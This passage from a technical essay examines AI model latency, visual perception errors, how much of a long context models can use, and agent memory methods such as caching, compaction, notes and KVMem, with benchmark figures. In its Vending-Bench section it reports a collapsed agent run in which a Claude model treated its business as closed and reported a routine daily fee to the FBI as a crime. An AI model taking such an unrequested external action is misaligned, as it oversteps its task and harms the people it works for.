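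Most of that time is spent running the old plan, and only a small part is computation. The model could replan as soon as it finished each computation, which would cut the worst case to about 150 ms on the same card, but successive plans may not join up smoothly. Faster chips help more here than in conversation, because they allow either more frequent plans or a larger model in the same time. They also make it easier to keep the model on the robot. The 13 ms for the network is an average under good conditions, and a robot that depends on a distant server also has to cope when the connection stalls.

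### Mistakes on easy images

A fast response is of little use if the model misreads what it sees. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

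The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and could answer at least one variant in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to an average of 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of 12 representative models scored 18.6% on the same measure.

Part of this drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A 3% error rate still matters for continuous perception, because an assistant making one such judgement per minute would make about 14 mistakes in an eight-hour day.

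Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. So generating more tokens before answering, the most direct way to use more compute, does little to reduce the largest group of errors. Presumably, a model that has misread the picture mostly keeps reasoning from the same mistake.

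The test overstates how often models fail on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 73% also depends on the mix of questions. But neither point explains why reasoning helps less with images, and the final test included newer models than the five used for selection.

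### Lost detail and poor use of detail

A system may answer a question about an image or video incorrectly because it shrank the image or skipped the frame, discarding the relevant detail before the language model received anything. Alternatively, the tokens may contain the detail, but the model fails to use it. More hardware helps directly with the first problem because it lets the system process more pixels and frames. It helps with the second only if developers use it for a better model.

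When a model answers a question about an image wrongly, the image tokens may have lacked the necessary detail, or the model may have failed to use it. One way to tell is to crop the relevant part of the image, enlarge it and ask again. If the answer is now right, the original tokens probably lacked the detail, although cropping also removes distractions. Another way is to repeat the question with the same image. The tokens are the same each time, so a model that lists five colours correctly on one try and wrongly on the next must have received enough information, since it would be unlikely to guess all five.

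By this reasoning, many of the best models' errors in *Humanity's First Exam* seem to come from poor use of visual information. The mugs and neon letters are large, and the models usually get such questions right. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, because the overall results don't separate the two causes.

Google's recommended settings suggest that the number of tokens an image needs depends on the task. For PDFs, it recommends 560 tokens per page and reports that doubling this rarely improves text recognition on standard documents, so any remaining errors there have little to do with lost detail. For operating a computer, where a small icon or a few letters can determine the right action, it recommends the highest setting, 2,240 tokens per image. In video, 70 tokens per frame are enough to recognise most actions but not to read dense text.

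Google warns that sampling video at one frame per second may miss details in fast action. A model can't recover a gesture that begins and ends between two frames, even at the highest resolution. Developers can raise the frame rate, but this fills the context window faster.

Google reports that its agentic mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens than fixed sampling on long videos, with results of about 7% higher quality. It is hard to tell what causes the higher quality. Fixed sampling puts about 5,500 frames of a 90-minute lecture into the context, relevant or not, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so the model may have made some of its errors because it missed the relevant moment among them. But the agentic mode can also inspect a chosen moment at a higher frame rate and resolution, which recovers detail that fixed sampling discards. To isolate the effect of choosing frames, Google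 would have to limit the agentic mode to the same frames that fixed sampling provides.

Choosing what to watch also takes time, because the model has to reason and fetch each piece before it answers. Google therefore recommends fixed sampling for clips under five minutes when a quick response matters. A live assistant would face this trade-off constantly, since looking more closely makes an answer more reliable but can easily take longer than the 200 ms a conversation allows.

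## How much of a long context models can use

With text, as with images, a model can have the answer in its context and still get the question wrong, and this happens more often as the context grows. A model that can find a planted sentence anywhere in a million tokens may lose track of a chain of references in 250,000. Usable context (the length up to which a model does a task reliably) therefore varies by task, but a specification sheet lists only the size of the context window.

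### Easier and harder tests

In the easiest tests, the model has to find one fact planted in a long text. A fact unrelated to the text around it stands out, so finding it is easier than most real searches. *100M Token Context Windows*, a 2024 post by the American start-up Magic, avoids this problem by using hashes, random strings that no model can guess or summarise. The prompt is a list of pairs such as "jJWlupoT → KmsFrnRa". The model is then given "YOJVrdjK" and has to supply its partner, "WKPUyWON". Most of this task is finding the earlier copy of the string, which one attention head can do, much as a head in Batitskaia's experiment found the earlier "lamb".

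Finding several similar facts is harder because the model can confuse them with other facts in the text. For example, the text might give a different number for each of a hundred cities, and the model has to find the numbers for four of those cities.

The NoLiMa benchmark tests whether models can find information by meaning, without relying on words shared between the question and the text. In one item, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The word "Dresden" appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching.

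Some tests require a model to follow a series of links, where each lookup depends on the one before. In Magic's version, each hash leads to the next, and the model has to list the whole chain. If each lookup succeeds 98% of the time, five in a row succeed only about 90% of the time.

Harder tests give the model a long job to do. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Suppose the machine is nearly empty on day 40. To decide what to do, the agent needs to know how much cash is left, whether it ordered more stock on day 37 and when that order is due. No one asks about the order, so the agent has to realise by itself that day 37 matters.

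### Early evidence that accuracy falls before the window is full

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia introduced RULER in 2024 because models had become nearly perfect at finding a single planted fact. Its 13 artificial tasks include finding multiple facts, tracing chains of variables, counting how often words appear and answering questions about documents. All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. The study set its threshold for satisfactory performance at the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. Only about half of the models met this low standard at 32,000 tokens.

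NoLiMa (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) reported a much steeper drop in tests of 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as well as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Much of the earlier success had apparently come from matching words in the question to words in the text.

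Longer tests may also be harder, so *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a study by the database company Chroma, varied the length of the input while holding the task fixed. In one experiment, 18 models answered the same questions about a user's past conversations, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). The models did better with the short version, so the extra text itself hurt performance, even though most of the models had plenty of room left in their context windows.

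All of these models are now obsolete, and the lengths at which they failed say little about current ones.

### Scores by length in 2026

The best recent figures come from GraphWalks, a benchmark by OpenAI. The prompt lists the links of a large network whose nodes have random names. The "parents" task asks which nodes link directly to a given node. The breadth-first search (BFS) task asks which nodes lie a certain number of steps away, so the model has to follow links. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it found. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, gives these scores for two of Anthropic's models, from the system card of June 2026:

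| Task | Prompt length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| BFS | 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| Parents | 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 |

When the prompt became four times as long, Mythos 5 went from 8.9 points below a perfect BFS score to 20.6 points below, and Opus 4.8 went from 14.1 to 31.9 points below. Both gaps grew by a factor of about 2.3. Some of the increase may be due to the task, since a longer prompt also describes a larger network.

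The task affects these scores more than the length does. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 has an F1 of 97.5 on the parents task, which requires finding direct links, and 79.4 on the BFS task, which requires following them. If usable context requires an F1 of at least 90, the model can use at least a million tokens for the parents task and somewhere above 256,000 for BFS. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that most leading models start to degrade at a few hundred thousand tokens. That estimate fits the BFS scores but is far too low for the parents task.

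Anthropic has released stronger models since June, and they may well have narrowed the gap. Mythos 5 lost about a third less than Opus 4.8 on BFS at a million tokens.

At shorter lengths, even cheaper models now do well. Each question in AA-LCR, a test by Artificial Analysis, requires reasoning across several real documents that total about 100,000 tokens. In a comparison that Subquadratic published in December, GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 82.2%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81.8% and Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. Two years earlier, 100,000 tokens was close to the limit for many models. The two Claude models now accept about ten times that, so the test doesn't measure how well they use the rest of their context windows.

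### Windows of 4 million tokens and more

The leading developers have stopped at context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a window of 1.05 million, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). That is no more than OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reported that context lengths were growing 30-fold per year. The best-known models have not kept up that pace, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was current when the article was written, already had a window of a million tokens. Cost is one reason. Epoch AI mentions that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but chose not to release it because it was so expensive to run.

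Some smaller companies' models accept longer contexts. Subquadratic's SubQ Savant accepts 4 million tokens, and the company reports that the model scores 92.6% on RULER at that length. Protea, which the start-up Refiant launched in July, accepts 10 million.

Fern 0.1, the first model from the start-up Mirendil, also has a context window of 10 million tokens, which Mirendil (2026) describes as "enough for days of an agent's work". The model has between 100 and 500 billion weights and takes only text and code. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reported in late October that 10 million tokens hold about 23 MB of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. That is about 2.3 characters per token, so code fills a window faster than the usual rule of four characters per token suggests. The model was not yet open to the public then, but developers could apply for early access.

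Fern's reported scores are 100% on single facts, 90% on finding one fact among many similar ones, and 45% on questions that require several linked facts. If each lookup succeeded 90% of the time, a model should answer a two-fact question correctly about 81% of the time, and its score would fall to 45% only when a question needed seven or eight lookups. Unless the questions needed that many, linking the facts must be difficult in itself.

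Savant's 92.6% doesn't rule out a weakness like Fern's, because it's an average over RULER's 13 tasks, eight of which are variations on finding planted facts. A model with perfect scores on those eight could average 81% on the other five and still reach 92.6%, as could a model with perfect scores on twelve tasks and 4% on the last one. An average this high does rule out widespread failure, which is impressive for an input of 4 million tokens.

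RULER's tasks are also artificial, and they are a weak measure of how well a model understands what it finds. Savant slightly outscores Sonnet 5.5 on AA-LCR but trails it on Fin-RATE, a test of financial work (52.2% to 64.8%), and on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering (66.4% to 71.0%). If a company's accounts fit into a million tokens, Sonnet may well be the better choice for working with them, despite its shorter window. Savant also scores 68% on LongBench V2, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The test's documents run up to 2 million tokens, but most are far shorter, so the overall score can't show how well Savant handles the longest ones.

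Mirendil has promised fuller long-context results, which should make Fern easier to judge. 杨 describes the company's RULER tests as a check of basic effectiveness.

The largest and oldest claim dates from August 2024, when Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million tokens, or about 750 novels. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips just to store the cache for one user at that length, while its own model needed a small fraction of one chip (quoted in Willison, 2024). The hash tests use random strings, which can't be compressed, so they are good evidence that a design like this can store and retrieve information, but they are not evidence that the model could follow the plot of even one novel.

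### Why accuracy falls with length

Researchers have proposed several causes, and they can all operate in the same model.

**Attention spread over many candidates.** The softmax function divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens a head considers. Suppose that one token is relevant, and that its score exceeds the scores of the other *N* − 1 tokens by a gap *g*. Its share of the attention is then:

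share = e*ᵍ* / (e*ᵍ* + *N* − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score, before softmax, is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. Getting half the attention takes a gap of 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. The necessary gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a model can learn to compensate to some extent, but an attention head that focuses well enough in short texts may spread its attention too widely in long ones.

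The evidence that accuracy falls because attention spreads across more tokens is mostly indirect. Hong and colleagues found that adding even one distractor, a sentence that resembles the right one but doesn't answer the question, lowered accuracy. This shows that the distractor competes with the right sentence, but a model could also choose it because it can't tell the two apart. Spreading attention would lower accuracy even if every other token were plainly irrelevant.

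Attention by itself ignores word order, so developers have to encode each token's position. Many models do this by rotating pairs of numbers in every query and key by an angle that depends on the position. Some pairs rotate so slowly that they don't complete a full turn even in the longest training text. In a longer text, these pairs reach angles the model has never encountered, and without a correction its output quickly turns to nonsense. Developers therefore slow the rotation until the angles in longer texts stay within the range used in training, then train the model a little more on long texts.

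That explains failures beyond the training length, but accuracy also falls within it. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is because longer distances between tokens are rarer in training. A text of *L* tokens contains only *L* − *d* pairs that are *d* tokens apart, so a text of 128,000 tokens has 127,999 examples of a distance of 1 but only one of the longest distance. An and colleagues changed the position numbers at run time so that far-apart tokens used distances that were more common in training. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than 10 points on long-context tests without further training, so poorly learned distances must have caused part of the decline, at least in those two models.

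Few documents run to a million tokens, so long training text is scarce. Developers can join shorter texts end to end, but if the last few sentences are enough to predict the next word, training doesn't teach the model to use earlier text. Some developers have used a stronger model to write training text whose distant parts depend on each other.

Subquadratic trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens and credits this for the model's retrieval in very long contexts. Savant also has a new attention design, so the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the design. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, has already made models much better at using their contexts. Reinforcement learning may matter more in future, because agents' records of their own work are long and have parts that depend on each other.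 The training-data explanation also overlaps with the previous one, since long distances are rare in training partly because long texts are rare.

A model with sparse attention can miss a relevant entry altogether if it selects the wrong ones. At a million tokens, each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compressed sparse layers selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries, or 0.4%. Selecting so few entries also keeps attention from spreading much. With the same score gap of 10, one relevant entry among the 1,024 selected and the 128 recent tokens would get about 95% of the attention, however long the context.

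Poor sparse selection can make models much worse at using a long context, but it isn't the original cause of the problem. Researchers can test its effect directly by changing the selection and leaving the rest of the model alone. In Park and Hwu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 19 points lower on RULER with the HiSA shortcut than with its full search. But even with the full search, the model missed 18% of the points, and many of the models that struggled in RULER's first study had no sparse selection.

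### Losing coherence in long tasks

Vending-Bench first appeared in 2025, in a paper by Backlund and Petersson. Agents started with $500 and could run a simulated vending business for many simulated months. A full run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human participant. But every model had runs that collapsed. In one, Sonnet treated the business as closed and, when it was still charged the $2 daily fee, reported this to the FBI as a crime.

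Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when these agents collapsed and when their memory filled up. Epoch AI also notes that agents in this test sometimes derail and lose large sums well before the context window is full.

A typical collapse starts with a small error, such as assuming that a delivery has arrived when it is only due that day. The agent then tries to restock from an empty storeroom and fails, and both the assumption and the failure become part of its context. Epoch AI describes a similar problem in ordinary use, where a model gives too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation and users find it easier to start a new chat. A larger window wouldn't help and could make the problem worse, because the mistakes would stay in context longer.

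More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model performed best on Vending-Bench at its high effort setting, not the maximum. Longer reasoning uses more tokens and gives the model more of its own text to be misled by, though the difference could also be chance.

OSWorld 2.0, a newer test, has 108 long tasks on a real Linux desktop. The agent sees screenshots, uses the mouse and keyboard, and has up to 500 steps. If an agent kept every screenshot at 2,240 tokens, the setting that Google recommends for computer use, 500 steps would take 1.12 million tokens and overflow a million-token window. Anthropic reported these results in September, averaged over five runs:

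| Model | Average credit for partial work | Tasks with every checkpoint passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

Fable 5.1 earns more than three quarters of the credit but fully completes well under half of the tasks. The gap is wider in the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model works through a file of emails, spreadsheets and templates to prepare a legal document. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the graders' criteria but met all of them in only 19.1% of the tasks. A typical task has 56 criteria, and missing any one of them, for example by forgetting a clause, fails the task.

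Some of these failures have causes other than context length. An agent can misread a screenshot or lack the legal knowledge a task requires. Anthropic's safeguards also stopped Fable 5.1 on some OSWorld tasks, which were then scored as zero. To isolate the effect of length, testers could stop an agent halfway through a task and give the unfinished work to a fresh copy with a short, accurate description of the situation. If fresh copies finished more often than agents that kept the full history, the long history would be the cause.

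Dividing the work among several agents avoids some of the problem, since each has its own window, which contains fewer of the others' mistakes. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which the model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. A lead agent that could create helpers had a higher final score than a single agent. The lead agent and its helpers also had a larger total token budget, which may account for some or all of the gain.

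Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can keep to a long task while it works through several million tokens, and that its results get better when it consults notes it has written for itself. Its context window holds one million tokens, so by the end of such a task most of the original text must have left the window, and the model depends on whatever its notes preserve.

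## Keeping state in files, summaries and saved caches

An agent that works for weeks produces far more text than its context window can hold, so the software around the model has to save the rest outside the window. It can save the text itself, a summary, or the KV cache that the model computed from the text. None of these changes the model's weights.

### Resending a project of 5 million tokens

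Suppose an agent spends two months rebuilding a retailer's accounting system. The work takes 1,000 steps, each adding 5,000 tokens of files, test results and the model's own text, for a total of 5 million tokens. The context window holds only 1 million. About 400,000 tokens in, the agent opens a file from the Leeds branch, which, unlike every other branch, writes dates with the day before the month. This causes no errors at the time, but at 4.6 million tokens the March sales report has the wrong totals because of the Leeds dates.

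For the first 200 steps, the application can resend the whole history with every request. This loses no text, but the 200 requests total about 100 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the history. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million fresh input tokens, they would cost $804.

Saving the KV cache between requests reduces this to about $30. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists $10 per million tokens for writing to a cache that lasts five minutes and $0.20 for reading from it. If the agent has 900,000 tokens in its context and waits more than five minutes for a person's answer, writing the cache again costs $9, whereas reading it before it expired would have cost $0.18. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a one-hour cache at twice the input price, which pays off after two reads.

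### Compaction

Once the window is nearly full, the software can replace the older text with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version in which the model summarises the conversation when the input passes a set length. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers the same feature on Amazon's cloud, says that later requests drop everything before the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends that developers request the summary themselves where they can, which lets an application summarise between subtasks instead of in the middle of one.

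If the software compacts at 900,000 tokens and each summary is 20,000 tokens long, the project needs five compactions. The summaries and all the cached input would cost about $144. If Fable 5.2 had a 5-million-token window at the same prices, resending everything would cost about $550.

Compaction loses detail. After the fifth compaction, 20,000 tokens have to represent 4.4 million. The Leeds dates caused no trouble when the agent first saw them, so the first summary might well contain only "imported the branch data successfully". Even if each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the detail, it would survive all five only 59% of the time.

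Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMem*, explain why better summaries can't fully solve this. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, a shorter text can't distinguish all possible histories, so some pairs must share a summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose the Leeds file writes dates with the day first in one history and the month first in another. If both histories produce the same summary, a model with only that summary can't determine which order the file uses. A good summariser keeps the differences that are likely to matter, but it has to predict which ones will matter before the later questions arrive.

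Developers can't always check what information remains after compaction. OpenAI, for example, returns its compacted context as an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler method that deletes old tool results, such as file contents, by a fixed rule. The agent can reopen a file after its contents have been removed from the context, but it needs a reason to do so.

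### Notes and search

An agent can also write notes to files as it works and read them at the start of later sessions. Anthropic's platform offers memory stores, which keep such files on the customer's infrastructure, and "skills", written procedures that Claude can load when a task needs them. Unlike a summary, a note can stay unchanged through any number of compactions, and people can read and correct it.

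Reading 20,000 tokens of notes from the cache in all 1,000 requests would cost only $4. But the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down, and notes can become outdated. If Leeds changes its date format in the second month and nobody edits the file, the agent will follow its old note and convert the dates wrongly.

With search, the software doesn't have to choose in advance what to save. It saves the complete record, which for this project is only about 20 MB of text, and splits it into passages. Typically a small model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes up, the software computes its embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the context. The model then has to process those passages again. In one of Chai and colleagues' tests, this came to 31,000 tokens of fresh input per question,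 which would cost about 25 cents at Fable 5.2's price.

The Leeds file is still in the record, but the agent might not find it. It might blame the wrong totals on currency conversion and never search for date formats. It might search for "errors in March sales", but the passage it needs may contain only branch codes and numbers, and so rank below dozens of passages about sales reports. Or the search might return a later file that describes the usual format for all branches, which the agent could mistake for the answer.

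### Saved caches on disk

*Where Should the KV Cache Live?* (2026) names several systems that spread saved caches across GPU memory, host memory and solid-state drives, but it is still unsettled which parts to keep in each.

DeepSeek keeps saved caches on drives. The sliding windows, which hold the latest 128 tokens in every layer, are the difficult part to store. With V4, DeepSeek saved these windows at the end of each prompt and reply. They took up nearly half of the disk cache, although they are useful for only a few minutes, while a conversation is active.

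The server could recompute the windows instead. Doing this exactly means rerunning 128 tokens for every layer, as with the decoder's windows in prefill, or 7,808 tokens in total for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the computation required was prohibitive in production.

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek uses the same shortcut as in prefill, which it calls bounded replay. The server reruns only the last 128 tokens of the saved text and accepts slightly inexact windows. It now keeps the windows in a pool that uses 10% of each machine's ordinary memory, and replays the tokens only when the windows have expired. The rest of the cache stays on disk for at least 72 hours. Leaving out the windows and shrinking the other entries cut disk use to an eighth of what V4-Flash needed.

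Whether a cache is worth saving also depends on its size. Yao and colleagues estimate that loading 100,000 tokens of cache for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Amazon's cloud storage takes about 5 seconds, at least as long as recomputing it. At that speed, V4.1-Flash's cache for the same number of tokens would load in 0.03 seconds.

Discounts for cached input are large. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The DeepSeek rows use the off-peak prices listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* in September. Peak prices are double.

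| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Cached price as a share of fresh | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 2.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 10% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | 10% | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.66 | $0.022 | 3.3% | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.22 | $0.007 | 3.2% | DeepSeek |

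Providers may also charge for writing a cache. For its cybersecurity model, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $20 per million tokens of fresh input, $25 to write a cache that lasts 30 minutes and $50 to write one that lasts 12 hours.

These lifetimes range from minutes to days, so saved caches currently make an assistant faster and cheaper but don't give it a longer memory. A cache also works only with the weights that produced it. When a developer replaces a model after ten weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, the new model has to process the old text from the beginning, so a system that has to remember things for months still has to store the text.

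### KVMem: searching a saved cache

An ordinary saved cache has to fit in the context window when the server restores it. KVMem removes this limit by restoring only the relevant parts. The idea comes from virtual memory, which lets a computer run programs larger than its memory by moving pages of data to and from the disk.

As the agent works, KVMem divides the cache into blocks of 32 tokens. It copies finished blocks from the GPU to host memory and, when that fills up, to a solid-state drive. For each block it also saves the average of the keys in each layer and head as a compact index. When new input arrives, the model processes it, and KVMem compares the resulting queries with the average keys of every earlier block *b*:

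relevance*_b_* = Σ*ₘ* mean*ₗ,ₕ* softmax*_b_*(q*ₗₘₕ* · k̄*ₗ_b_ₕ* / √d)

The sum covers the new tokens *m*, and the mean covers the layers *l* and heads *h*. This is the usual attention calculation, except that one average key k̄ stands for 32 tokens. KVMem then loads the highest-scoring blocks in their original order, along with the first and most recent blocks.

The loaded blocks now sit next to each other, so any positions already encoded in their keys would be wrong. KVMem therefore saves the keys without positions and adds new positions when it loads them. The model then processes the new input a second time, now able to attend to the old blocks, and writes its reply. The selection of blocks stays fixed until the next step. Chai and colleagues chose this schedule after studying eight runs of a coding agent, in which the pattern of attention to earlier text changed 37 times as much between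 steps as within a step.

For the accounting project, a view of 64,000 tokens would hold 1.3% of the history. KVMem could also miss the Leeds file, but it searches at every step, so the agent doesn't have to decide to search. But with Qwen3.6-27B, the model Chai and colleagues used, the saved cache would take about 174 GB, nearly 9,000 times as much space as the text.

They compared KVMem with summaries alone and with summaries plus text search:

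| Test and length of history in tokens | Full history | Summary only | Summary and search | KVMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S, about 115,000 | 86.6% | 45.6% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| MemoryAgentBench, over 256,000 | – | 27.5% | 34.8% | 41.0% |
| AgentLongBench, up to 256,000 | 59.5% | 15.8% | 47.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentLongBench, 512,000 | – | 22.5% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| AgentLongBench, 1 million | – | 32.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% |

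LongMemEval-S tests recall of a user's past chats. MemoryAgentBench includes tests of learning new rules and handling contradictory facts, and AgentLongBench requires an agent to solve a task from what it observed in a long simulated run. Summaries alone did badly on all three benchmarks, partly because every method except full history had only 32,000 to 100,000 tokens of active context. A product with a million-token window wouldn't need to summarise the shorter histories.

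Text search recovered most of what the summaries lost, so KVMem's advantage in accuracy over a system that uses both is uneven. KVMem was clearly faster, taking 0.4 to 1.8 seconds to prepare for an answer. Text search took 11 to 39 seconds, not counting the time to write the summaries.

In a more realistic test, Qwen3.8-27B attempted 16 programming tasks from DeepSWE four times each with KVMem and four times each with compaction alone. It succeeded in 31 of 64 runs (48.4%) with KVMem and 28 of 64 (43.8%) with compaction alone. Chance could easily explain this difference, since its standard error is about 9 percentage points if the runs are treated as independent. KVMem also reduced the average prefill time per task from 212 to 95 seconds, but total working time fell only from 52.5 to 45.8 minutes because prefill is a small part of it.

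KVMem also runs on a laptop whose GPU has 24 GB of memory. The model processes 80,000 tokens at a time, selected from a history of up to a million, and generates about 50 tokens per second. On a server, Chai and colleagues extended the history to 10 million tokens. GPU memory use stayed near 37 GB, and the delay before the first token rose from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. These runs did not test whether the model found the right information.

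The model never attends to the whole history at once, so KVMem doesn't help with questions that depend on thousands of scattered details. Running KVMem also requires control of the software that runs the model, which customers of closed models don't have. A provider could build something similar into its own service, but the current version handles only one user's history at a time.

### Tests of memory across sessions

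LongMemEval-S has become too short to test memory in the leading models, since its histories fill only about a tenth of their context windows. Giving a model the full history is also hard to beat on accuracy. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LongMemEval. The model scored 66.6% with the full history, 65.6% with the paper's own memory system, StateMem, and 59.4% with an earlier system, Mem0.

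*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that LongMemEval and similar benchmarks, including BEAM, which has conversations of up to 10 million tokens, check only whether the system gives the right answer. An agent might correctly answer that a customer has moved and still send the parcel to the old address.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer histories, totalling about 25 or 115 million tokens. They contain records of agents using websites such as a shop's administration pages. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, such as the steps of a common task or a button that doesn't work as expected. A memory system has to find up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, uses that evidence to answer the question.

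| Memory system | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| Search over records and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 s |
| AgentRunbook-R, a more elaborate search | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 s |
| Codex, searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 s |
| AgentRunbook-C, Codex with added guidance | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 s |

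Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4-mini, did much better than a single search because it can open a file, notice a useful name and search again. In the accounting project, an agent working this way might search for "March", find that the errors all come from one branch and then open the Leeds file. A wait of two or three minutes is acceptable for a job that takes days but far too long for a conversation. The history more than quadrupled between the two versions, but Codex's score fell by only 1.2 points. This suggests that ordinary files can serve as memory for histories much longer than any current context window.

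### Whether notes can hold skill

People get better at their work in ways they can't fully explain. An experienced accountant may sense that a set of books is wrong before finding the error, and be unable to write down how. If much of the value of experience is of this kind, a longer notes file won't capture it, and neither will a saved cache, which contains only what the model computed from the text. Lasting skill would then require a learned memory or a change to the weights.

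But notes can contain examples as well as rules. An agent could save 200 corrections from one client, and a model might pick up the client's taste from them even though nobody could describe it. The leading models also start a job with a lot of general skill, and much of what they lack is local knowledge, such as the date format in Leeds, which a note can record in one sentence.

Wu and colleagues found some support for keeping notes. On questions about how to carry out a task, adding notes to plain search raised the score from 41.5% to 52.8% with the shorter history and from 29.3% to 43.4% with the longer one. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini the right excerpts and notes directly, it scored 90.5% on these questions. So written records can convey procedures well, but finding the right ones is harder.

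Results were worse on questions about recurring problems, which Wu and colleagues call "gotchas". With the same help, GPT-5.4-mini answered only 46.7% correctly, and 51.7% when it worked through the right files inside Codex. Something other than search must be limiting the model here, possibly a lack of skill. But each of these questions comes with a screenshot, which the model may have misread, and the percentages suggest there were only about 29 questions. GPT-5.4-mini is also much weaker than the current leading models.

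The benchmark can't settle the argument, because people wrote its questions and answers in words, so it excludes any skill that words can't express. A better test would be to give one copy of a model three months of notes and examples, train another copy on the same material, and compare their speed and mistakes on new tasks.

Well-organised notes and examples will probably help a lot with office work, since most of that work is already text. They look less promising for a robot that has to adjust its grip within a fraction of a second. The model also has to find and apply the right note every time, among everything else in its context, and models still do this unreliably. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because reading 100,000 tokens of notes from Fable 5.2's cache costs 2 cents.

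## Keeping state in fixed-size memories and in weights

Files, summaries and saved caches leave the model unchanged. A model can also store what it reads in a fixed-size set of numbers that it keeps updating, either in a recurrent state separate from the weights or in some of the weights themselves. This memory stays the same size however long the history gets, but new information has to share space with the old.

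### How a recurrent state stores information

Linear attention, which 18 of the 24 layers in Batitskaia's small Qwen model use, computes a query, a key and a value for each token, as ordinary attention does. But instead of storing every key and value, the layer adds their product to a single matrix S:

S*ₜ* = S*ₜ*₋₁ + v*ₜ*k*ₜ*ᵀ

Here v*ₜ*k*ₜ*ᵀ is a grid that multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key. To read the memory, the layer multiplies S by the query:

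output*ₜ* = S*ₜ*q*ₜ* = Σ*ᵢ* (k*ᵢ* · q*ₜ*) v*ᵢ*

Each stored value contributes to the output in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention also favors closer matches, but its softmax can give nearly all the weight to the best one. Without the softmax, the output mixes values that have similar keys.

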